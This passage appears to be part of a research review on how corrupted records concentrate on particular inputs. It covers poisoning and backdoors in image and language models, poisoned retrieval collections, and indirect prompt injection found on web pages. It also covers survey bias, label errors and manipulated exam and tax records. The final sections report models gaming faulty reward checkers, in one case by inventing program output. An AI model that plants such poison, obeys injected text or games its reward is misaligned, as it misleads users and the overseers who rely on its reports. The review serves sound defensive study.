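"Fantasy" and closely related concepts together make up 0.047% of the 600 million images. If the 2% figure holds for larger datasets, an attack on them would take about 5,600 poisoned images. Doubling the dataset with the same mix of subjects would double that number. For ordinary concepts, the attacker therefore needs a fixed but small share of the data, about 0.001% in this example.

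The timing of the clean data may matter too. The researchers also attacked existing models that had already seen an average of 986,000 clean images related to each concept. When they updated these models with 100,000 new images, 750 simple mislabelled images were enough for an 85% success rate, despite equalling less than 0.1% of the number of earlier clean images. This is probably because the poison is offset mainly by the few related clean images in the same update.

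Two experiments tested poisoning without a trigger in language models whose clean fine-tuning data had no examples of the target task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poison taught the model to mention something specific, such as a year or a country, whenever it wrote a certain kind of text, such as a poem. No clean example covered that kind of text, so every fine-tuning example that did was poisoned, a local rate of 100%, as with a trigger.

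Ten poisoned examples were sometimes enough to make a model do what the attacker wanted. In the most vulnerable configuration, 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time. Average success was lower, however, at 39% for poems and 22% and 12% for the two kinds of story. Model size made no significant difference between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, but the training method made a large one. Average success was 43% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 5% when the researchers updated all the weights.

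Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, also poisoned 10 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples, but compared two goals. The attack succeeded 79% of the time when the goal was to make a model recommend a fictional chemistry textbook, and 43% of the time when it was to make the model repeat a false claim about aromaticity, a basic concept in chemistry. When the poisoned examples came from a different field than the target questions, the figures for similar goals were 69% and 22%. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false claims are harder to implant because the pretraining data contains correct information that contradicts them, whereas nothing in it contradicts an advertisement for a fictional book.

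If that is right, a dataset's own clean examples are only part of what protects an input. A well-documented fact has some protection even when the fine-tuning data never mention it, while a new product or an obscure company has little. *Thought-Transfer* also reports that success rises with the poisoning rate, reaching over 80% at 2%, but again a higher rate also means more poisoned examples.

The table compares the experiments that varied the amount of clean data.

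| Experiment | Unwanted behaviour | Poison needed | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | More than 100 and at most 250 documents | Almost none |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 examples | Almost none |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Theft of credentials after a date | At least 750 examples, usually 1,000 or more | No protection, and a better-hidden backdoor |
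| Clarke and colleagues | German for one user name | 5,000 examples used | A stronger backdoor if the clean data resemble the poison |
| Shan and colleagues | Wrong image for an ordinary word | About 2% of the related clean images | Protection in proportion to the related clean images |

Only the last row covers an input that ordinary people use and that also has clean training examples. The results for triggers therefore don't show that 250 documents could change a model's answers about a well-known medicine.

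### How much targets differ

Some inputs are much easier to attack than others, even when the number and share of poisoned examples are the same. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could slightly alter 1% of the 50,000 training images and wanted the model to put one particular test image in a chosen wrong class. The study left out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger.

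For 100 pictures of planes, each paired with each of the nine wrong classes, the attack worked 79% of the time on average. It always worked for 59% of these pairs, but worked less than 40% of the time for another 17%.

The researchers could partly predict which test images were vulnerable without running an attack. They trained many models on clean data and recorded how often each test image was labeled correctly throughout training. Among images of planes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 that these models labeled correctly least often and 47% on the 50 they labeled correctly most often.

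The difference in attack success between images that are hard for models and those that are easy tends to grow as the poisoning budget shrinks. For pictures of dogs, a 1% budget gave success rates of 99% on hard images and 96% on easy ones. At 0.1%, or 50 altered images, the rates were 66% and 26%. Tests with a large budget can therefore miss differences that matter to an attacker with a small one.

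Xu and colleagues did not measure the value of the targets. If valuable inputs are often unusual cases that models find hard, they may be easier to attack than the average suggests, though a valuable but typical input may be harder. The prediction is also too weak to show that any single input is safe. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack method and −0.51 for another. On a dataset with 200 classes and 500 training images in each, the prediction did not work consistently, which the researchers attributed to models that had not learned the classes well enough.

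## Attacks on particular search queries and retrieved documents

A false document that a model reads while answering a question takes effect immediately, whereas poison in training data has to survive any later training. Many systems give models documents to read through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, a search program picks the few documents in a large collection that look most relevant, and the model writes its answer from them.

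Suppose a collection holds 5 million documents and the search program passes the top five to the model. If an attacker adds five false documents that rank highest for one question, the global corruption rate is only 0.0001%, but the rate among the documents retrieved for that question is 100%. The rate for questions on other subjects is still zero. Adding another 5 million genuine documents does not lower the 100% rate unless some of them outrank the false ones.

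The earlier budget calculations assumed that a false record causes errors only on the input it concerns. Retrieval comes close to meeting that assumption because the search program returns the false documents for the question they target. The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the collection.

### Experiments with poisoned collections

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was an early demonstration. With five false texts per target question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The prompt instructed the model to answer from the retrieved texts or say it didn't know, and gave it no reason to doubt them. The result is now mostly of historical interest, since models and search methods have changed.

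*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) measured how poisoning affects the retrieved evidence. In the experiment, LightRAG, an open-source retrieval system, answered 150 questions about UK building regulations, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The attack targeted 75 questions at a time, and each question was asked three times. The table averages the results over the two sets of 75.

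| False passages per question | References per answer | False share of references | Correct value missing | Attacker's value given instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | About 22% | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 9.2 | About 32% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 11.9 | About 42% | 61% | 24% |

Even a single false passage appeared among the references of every poisoned answer. Adding more therefore couldn't improve the attacker's chance of being read, but it changed the balance of the evidence. Genuine references rose from about 3.5 to 7 per answer, so the false passages didn't displace them, whereas in the example with five places every false document takes the place of a genuine one.

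That may partly explain why the success rate was so much lower than in *PoisonedRAG*. The scoring also counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave the false value without the true one. In a separate test with three forged notices of amendment, all 18 answers presented the false value as the current rule, but the scoring still marked many correct because they also gave the true value as the old rule.

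The collection held 375 false passages, five for each of 75 targeted questions, alongside 850 genuine ones. Accuracy on untargeted questions fell by 4 percentage points, but the evidence of harm was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of just under 1. Even at this very high overall corruption rate, most of the damage stayed on the targeted questions.

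He's thesis also weighted errors by how dangerous they would be in a building, which barely changed the error rate. Dangerous mistakes were apparently about as easy to cause as harmless ones. However, a second round of danger ratings matched the first on only 91 of the 150 questions. The collection was tiny, and false passages would face more competition in a larger one.

Fact-checking agents might be harder to fool, because they break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. He, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked two such agents in *Fact2Fiction*. Each claim had its own collection of about 823 genuine items from web searches, and the researchers added about eight false items, or 1% of that number.

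Those eight items made up 65% of the evidence that one agent, DEFAME, retrieved and 25% of what the other, InFact, retrieved. They reversed the verdict on 42% of the claims that DEFAME had previously judged correctly and 46% of those that InFact had. The share of false evidence is therefore only a rough guide to how many verdicts an attack will reverse. A cruder attack supplied half of DEFAME's evidence but reversed only 18% of its verdicts.

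The researchers also tried a poison rate of 0.1%, which allows at most one false item per claim. Their attack still reversed more verdicts than the four others they compared it with. Both rates are percentages of the items collected for one claim. Eight items are about 0.002% of the items in all 500 collections in the benchmark.

The attack's success also depended on the model. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. When He and colleagues ran DEFAME on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead, the 1% attack reversed about a quarter of the verdicts.

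The researchers chose the targets in all these experiments, so the results can't show which questions real attackers would pick. Finding that out requires looking at what people have actually planted on the web.

### Spam on lucrative searches

Search engines had to deal with planted pages long before chatbots existed. One common form of spam is cloaking, in which a website shows one page to the search engine and another to its visitors. *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability* (Chellapilla and Chickering, 2006) tested whether cloaking was more common in results for searches that make money.

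They took two lists from the records of Microsoft's search engine: the 5,000 most frequent queries in a month and the 5,000 that earned the most advertising revenue in a day. Only 826 queries were on both lists. For every query, they collected the top 200 results from each of three search engines.

Their software flagged 8.2% of the pages for popular queries and 9.8% of those for lucrative ones. Judging by samples that people checked, 73% of the flagged pages for popular queries were spam, compared with 98.5% for lucrative ones. Cloaked spam therefore made up about 6.0% of the results for popular queries and 9.7% for lucrative ones.

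Spammers did favour valuable inputs, but lucrative queries had only about 1.6 times as much spam as popular ones. This is much less concentrated than an attack by an adversary who corrupts only the top 1% of inputs. However, popular queries are valuable too, because a page that ranks well on them gets many visitors. The study had no list of ordinary queries, and a comparison with those might have shown a much larger gap.

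Spam was more uneven within each list. The 100 most affected queries had, on average, ten times as much spam as the other 4,900, so 2% of the queries accounted for about 17% of the spam. But Chellapilla and Chickering ranked these queries by how much spam they had, so the most affected queries weren't necessarily the most lucrative.

The figures also cover only spam that got past the search engines' own filters. If the engines filtered results for lucrative queries more strictly, spammers' efforts were more concentrated on those queries than the figures suggest.

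Investigators tend to look for attacks where attackers can make money, which can make attackers seem more selective than they are. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, also from 2006, instead checked links from a general web directory and estimated that more than 50,000 of the pages used cloaking to mislead search engines. Cloaking therefore extended beyond the results of a few lucrative searches, though a count of pages can't show which searches their owners wanted to rank for.

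### Propaganda and data voids

An attacker who can't compete on a well-covered subject may do better on one that reliable sources have neglected. Researchers call such a subject a data void. A search on it returns few genuine documents, so a handful of false ones can produce a high local corruption rate.

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether Russian propagandists were exploiting this to influence chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots in March on false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

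*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the network produces nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. This suspected tactic became known as LLM grooming.

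Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less to worry about. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the claim.

Five very specific questions from NewsGuard produced 14 citations. Another five, which closely matched obscure Pravda stories on subjects such as biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, produced the other 20. The three questions about broad claims that well-known news outlets had already debunked produced none.

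Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argued that if grooming worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones that could evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it.

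Alyukov and colleagues' argument counts against the idea that propagandists have broadly corrupted chatbots' answers. It is weaker against the idea that propagandists target data voids, because deliberate targeting and accident would both produce many citations on obscure subjects and few on well-covered ones. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some data voids artificially.

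An article in Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be trying to influence chatbots through data voids.

The two sides mostly disagree about intent. Whichever side is right, the corruption appears where there are few good sources, and republishing existing stories is cheap. There is less evidence that the affected questions are valuable. Alyukov and colleagues point out that a false claim reaches someone only if that person asks a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. That will be rare in normal use, but could become more common if a rumour leads many people to look up the same obscure claim.

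Both tests started from false claims that investigators already knew about, so they measure how chatbots respond to questions about those claims, not how often users ask such questions or how the propagandists chose their subjects. The 33% and 5% figures can't be compared directly because the tests used different questions and scoring.

### Instructions planted on web pages

A web page can also contain instructions for any AI system that reads it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, works when a model treats text from the page as a command. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for phrases typical of such instructions. They confirmed cases on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million.

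If a search program picked five pages at random, it would include one of these 9,676 pages about once in 25,000 searches. But all of them were on just 285 of the archive's 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers found another 2,046 pages through two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They then sorted the instructions from all three sources by purpose. An instruction can have more than one purpose, so the counts below add up to more than the total of 15,387.

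| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

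Few of these people seem to have sought the most valuable target. Many were trying to keep AI systems away from their own pages, where adding a line of text takes almost no effort. About 10% of the instructions were meant to promote something, which is closer to the search spam of 2006. Only 48 were meant to promote a job candidate to a hiring system, and attempts to steal information were even rarer.

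The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than elsewhere, whatever the subject, and most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had unusually high rates, sometimes even when they were popular. Banking and air travel sites had lower rates. Khodayari and colleagues think this is probably because those sites are more tightly controlled.

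This gives some support to the argument that people guard valuable things better. A bank's website is a more valuable place to plant an instruction than an obscure blog, but much harder to get into. Job and shopping sites involve money and have pages that outsiders can write, and the instructions were more common there. The pattern fits attackers who weigh value against difficulty better than attackers who consider value alone.

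Most of the instructions didn't work. The researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from, giving the models each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 8% for small models that received only the plain text of the page, and 0.6% for closed-source models across all formats. Summarising is a fairly safe task, though, and these tests don't show what would happen with an agent that can send emails or make purchases.

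Google published a similar search in April 2026 and also found mostly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI systems. Malicious cases were few and crude, but their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as AI agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

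It is less clear how organised the attackers are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint took the reuse of wording across several sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. But people copying a joke or a defensive notice from one another would also produce such reuse.

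Both searches relied on known phrases, so they were best at finding crude, widely copied attacks. They also missed most social media and pages behind a login. Neither search would be likely to find an instruction written for one company's hiring system, which might appear in a single document and in new wording. These figures therefore probably underrepresent the attacks most carefully aimed at valuable targets.

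## Where errors fall when nobody is attacking

Most false records get into a dataset without any attacker. Workers misread blurry pictures, some people never answer surveys, and others misreport numbers in their own favour. If such errors were spread evenly across all inputs, the global corruption rate would describe them well.

Ordinary errors can concentrate on people under-represented in the data, on difficult inputs, or on records that someone would gain by changing. The evidence is strongest for under-representation, because researchers could compare some very large surveys with official counts. The evidence for difficult inputs is clear for images but less so for text. People do distort valuable records, but the best evidence comes from cases where the people who wanted the change also controlled the record.

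### Under-represented people

A survey goes wrong when the people who answer it differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error:

survey average − true average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

f is the share of the population that responds, so the middle factor is zero when everyone responds and grows as fewer do. σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and it measures how hard the problem is. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one response is enough. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person responds. It is zero if people's answers are unrelated to their willingness to respond.

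Suppose a city has a million adults and half of them are vaccinated. If 11% of the vaccinated and 9% of the unvaccinated respond to a survey, it gets 55,000 responses from vaccinated people and 45,000 from unvaccinated people. The survey's estimate is 55%, 5 percentage points too high. The middle factor is √9 = 3 because f is 10%, and σ is 0.5. The correlation is therefore 0.05/(3 × 0.5), or about 0.033.

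A random sample of 100 people would typically be off by the same 5 points, so the survey's effective sample size is 100. A researcher who treated the 100,000 responses as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.3 points. Doubling the number of responses from each group would shrink that margin but leave the 5-point error unchanged.

The effective sample size is roughly f/((1−f)ρ²), which depends on the number of responses only through f. In a country of 100 million adults with the same f and ρ, ten million responses would also be worth 100 random ones. Meng's example is the 2016 US election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so. At that correlation, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are worth about 400 random ones.

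Every response in the city survey is true, but the sample looks like a random one in which someone replaced 5% of the records, taking out only unvaccinated people and putting in vaccinated ones. Total-variation contamination covers this case, and an analyst who knew that ε was 5% could correctly conclude that the estimate might be 5 points off. But the analyst can't learn ε from the survey. As Meng points out, ρ can't be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample responded.

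In 2021 researchers could calculate ρ because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published counts of vaccinated adults. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with these counts. By May, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, overestimated it by 14. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by only 4.

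In a population of 255 million adults, a correlation of about 0.01 is enough to produce the Facebook survey's error. The survey's effective sample size in April was below 10. According to Bradley and colleagues, a 5% error in the CDC's figures would change the 17-point error to somewhere between 14 and 20 points. KFF Health News reported that the CDC could mistake later doses for first ones. If it did, the true vaccination rate was lower than the official one, and the surveys were even further off.

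Under-representation explains part of this. Adults with no education beyond high school made up 39% of the population but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. However, the Household Pulse survey corrected for education and race and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Vaccinated people were probably more likely to respond within the groups it corrected for. Hu and colleagues cite these surveys in their work on multigroup robustness as a case of corruption confined to certain groups, which is only partly right because an analyst may not know which groups to look at.

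The designers of the Facebook survey objected that they had built it to track changes and compare places. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, calculate that by that summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. They also note that Meng's formula assumes people answer truthfully, so a correlation calculated from the total error may reflect false answers as well as missing ones.

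In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) later tested the same survey in the US and India. The table gives median results.

| What the survey estimated | Error in percentage points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination rate, US | 12.8 | 15 |
| Change since the previous estimate, US | 0.7 | 10,113 |
| Vaccination rate, India | 39.0 | 2 |
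| Change since the previous estimate, India | −0.3 | 1,922 |

Changes are easier to estimate because a constant bias cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from another. But small errors in the same direction add up. An error of 0.7 points a week comes to about 10 points over the 14 weeks of the US comparison. A survey can therefore track weekly changes fairly well and still, as Bradley and colleagues found, overestimate the overall rise.

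Failures of this size are avoidable. Pew Research Center's *Polls on COVID-19 vaccination closely align with CDC data* found that estimates from public polls were within about 2.8 percentage points of the official vaccination rate. The Axios–Ipsos panel recruited people by post and gave tablets to those without internet access.

### Difficult inputs

Label errors are easier to study than missing responses because researchers can relabel the data. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid three workers per image to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and 40% of images had at least one wrong label. Taking the majority vote for each image reduced the error rate to 9%.

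If the three workers' errors had been independent, about 44% of images would have had at least one wrong label. The actual share was lower, so errors were concentrated on certain images, though only moderately. Workers often confused similar classes, such as trucks and cars. Wei and colleagues also sorted the images within each class into five groups by appearance and found that error patterns differed between groups far more than chance could explain.

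Where the errors fell affected training. Wei and colleagues made a second, artificial set of labels that matched the human error rates for each class but placed the errors at random within the class. A standard network trained on the human labels was 4 to 9 percentage points less accurate than one trained on the artificial labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was about 1 point, and a few methods designed for noisy labels kept it below 1 point on both datasets.

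For a few CIFAR-100 classes, including shrews and streetcars, the label workers chose most often was wrong. This error is systematic, meaning it recurs whenever an input has a certain property, and asking more workers would probably not fix it. It also violates the central assumption of Massart noise, that the true label is always the more likely one.

Errors look even more concentrated in newer evidence from ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a careful relabelling of 50,000 test images, which found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. By these numbers, about 4% of the images account for a fifth of the wrong labels.

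This does not show that people make more mistakes on difficult images, because a classifier that correctly names the object in a mislabelled image is counted as wrong. Selecting the images that classifiers miss therefore also selects the mislabelled ones. Only 11% of the selected images showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could name, which is what someone looking for hard cases would want.

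Researchers build harder tests by keeping the images that models get wrong. These images are the most valuable for measuring progress, but selecting them this way raises the corruption rate among them, even when nobody tampers with the data. In ImageNet-Hard, a test built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

In text datasets, where errors fall seems to depend more on how the dataset was made than on how difficult the items are. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave about 21,000 test items to 114 models and flagged those on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. They flagged 5% of items overall, but the share ranged from less than 1% to 32% across different parts of the data. GPT-5.4, one of the 114 models, weighed the judgments of several strong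 models and classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of opinion.

The mathematics problems from one source came in five levels of difficulty, and the share flagged was below 1% at every level and slightly lower at the hardest than at the easiest. The 32% came from a set of chat questions whose official answers were deliberately brief, while the rejected answers were detailed but contained planted errors. Models often preferred the detailed answer, and some of the planted errors were apparently too small to make it worse than the brief one. The rule that produced the labels caused these errors, so they recurred wherever it gave a bad result.

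When language models label data, their error rates also correlate only weakly with item difficulty. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the model. But the models rated the difficulty themselves and rated almost every item easy, which could hide a stronger link.

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between 1.4% and 48% of the choices in public datasets are wrong. The upper figure is close to what random choice would produce, and some of these errors are probably differences of taste. The range is so wide that a single corruption rate for preference data would mean little.

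It is less clear where the errors fall within each dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that wrong choices are mixed in with pairs that are hard to judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical annotator often scores similar answers at least 15 points apart, so the inconsistency is not confined to a few careless people. Some training methods, including the one in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), allow the error rate to depend on the content of each pair, but that paper assumes the dependence and does not measure it.

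Sometimes errors are so common that it hardly matters where they fall. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training examples that each pair a question with a database query and had to correct 372 of them (62%). They attribute the errors to the ambiguity of ordinary language, which would make some questions much more error-prone than others. But with 62% of examples wrong, incorrect examples would outnumber correct ones even if the errors were spread evenly.

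### Records that somebody gains by changing

New York's high-school students have to pass state exams called Regents to graduate, and for years teachers at their own schools marked the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found too few scores just below the pass marks and too many just above. It estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near those marks. Having a score inflated past the pass mark raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points.

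These errors fell where they had the largest effect, because a point added to a score far from the pass mark would have changed little for the student. An analyst comparing average scores could easily miss them, because each change was only a few points. A model trained to predict who has barely passed would learn from the most corrupted part of the data.

Tax records show a similar pattern. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, matched leaked customer lists from offshore financial institutions to Scandinavian wealth records. They estimate that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about 25% of the taxes they owed, whereas random audits had found evasion below 5% at every level of wealth.

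The two figures differ so much because ordinary audits rarely uncover money hidden abroad. Random audits therefore showed a low and fairly even error rate, even though the largest errors were in the records of the very rich. The 25% figure is less certain than the audit figures because it depends on how well the leaked lists represent offshore wealth.

In both cases, the people who distorted the records had a motive and an opportunity. High stakes alone would not be enough to cause distortion, and might even make records cleaner if valuable records get more scrutiny. The Regents exams come close to a direct test of this, because the manipulation disappeared when the state and New York City changed how the exams were scored, even though the stakes stayed high.

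More checking can also remove errors that selection has concentrated. For ImageNet-A, another test built from images that a classifier got wrong, people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied only the classifier step to ordinary ImageNet images, 24% of the selected images had wrong labels. One annotator found wrong labels on about 10% of a sample from the finished ImageNet-A, no higher than the rate in ImageNet as a whole. The two sets of images came from different sources, so the human check may not account for the whole difference.

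Checking catches fewer errors when the checkers share the original workers' blind spots. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels before release and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. The later relabelling put the error rate for its ImageNet images at about twice that.

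## When training seeks out the errors in its reward signal

In a fixed dataset, errors stay where people or attackers put them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own training examples. It generates answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, including any bad answers that the signal scores highly. This differs from poisoning because no adversary places the errors, and training itself moves the model towards them.

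The reward usually comes from an automatic checker or a learned reward model. An automatic checker compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's program against a set of tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A learned reward model is a second model that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty checkers. Most of the training they cover follows the same steps:

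1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer 0 or 1.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Random errors shrink the signal

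Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate, the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, the average reward is ρ⁺ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ⁻ for a right one, a difference of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. With ρ⁺ = 10% and ρ⁻ = 20%, right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Subtracting the group average removes the reward common to both kinds of answer, so the model learns only from this difference.

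Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens over a long training run. In their equations, wrong answers eventually disappear if the factor 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the right answers disappear. They also added random errors to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, and the sign of the factor correctly predicted whether accuracy rose or fell.

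Random errors therefore only delay learning in this theory, but the delay can be very long. Late in training, the probability of a wrong answer after t steps is proportional to 1/t² if the checker is perfect, but to 1/t if it sometimes rejects right answers. Cutting that probability to a hundredth then takes 100 times as many steps, rather than the 10 times needed with a perfect checker.

Real training runs stop long before that, so a delay often lowers final accuracy. At a factor of 0.3, the Python model's accuracy ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Reward errors also harm some models more than others. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by only 4 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were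 flipped, although the factor was still 0.4.

### One error rate, very different effects

Suppose that on every question the model has a 0.1% chance of giving a wrong answer that fools the checker, and that the checker accepts every right answer. A low false-positive rate like this can do almost no harm on easy questions but ruin the reward on hard ones.

| Chance of a right answer | Right answers accepted per million tries | Wrong answers accepted per million tries | Share of reward that goes to wrong answers |
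|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

The result depends on whether the errors are random. If they are, a given wrong answer passes only about once in a thousand tries, while a right answer always passes. Right answers still have the advantage on the hardest question, but the model needs 100,000 tries on average to produce one it can learn from.

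If the errors are systematic, the same wrong answers pass every time and receive the same reward as right ones. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of right answer receive the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually takes over. The same mathematics should apply to a wrong answer that always passes. On the easiest question in the table, right answers start out 100 times as common as the fooling ones, so they should take over. On the hardest question, the fooling answers start out 100 times as common as the right ones, so training could turn a 0.1% error into a 100% error. That is the largest error the earlier bound for a changed population allows when some answers become 1,000 times as common.

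This calculation treats each question separately, but a model that learns from easy questions may get better at hard ones, which would make right answers less rare. On the other hand, it assumes that the checker is equally reliable on every question, and real checkers may not be. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker that had no answer key. The checker rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. It also caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't show how the checker's errors would change during training.

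### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) directly compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect checker is easy to write, and added errors of their choice to the checker. The table shows how often each model was right after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
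|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

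Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Random errors mostly had small effects, although rejecting half of the right answers lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points.

Systematic false negatives acted much like random errors, because the models learned to give correct answers in a form that the checker accepted. They did this even when the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Training was slower in both cases but still succeeded.

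If a checker rejects every way of writing the right answer, the model can't avoid the false negative by rephrasing. Egashira and colleagues point out that when a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

Systematic false positives did far more damage, but the amount depended on the trigger. A model that started its answers with "Certainly" could still do the sum properly, but it stopped improving because nearly every answer now earned the full reward. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output, so it unlearned arithmetic.

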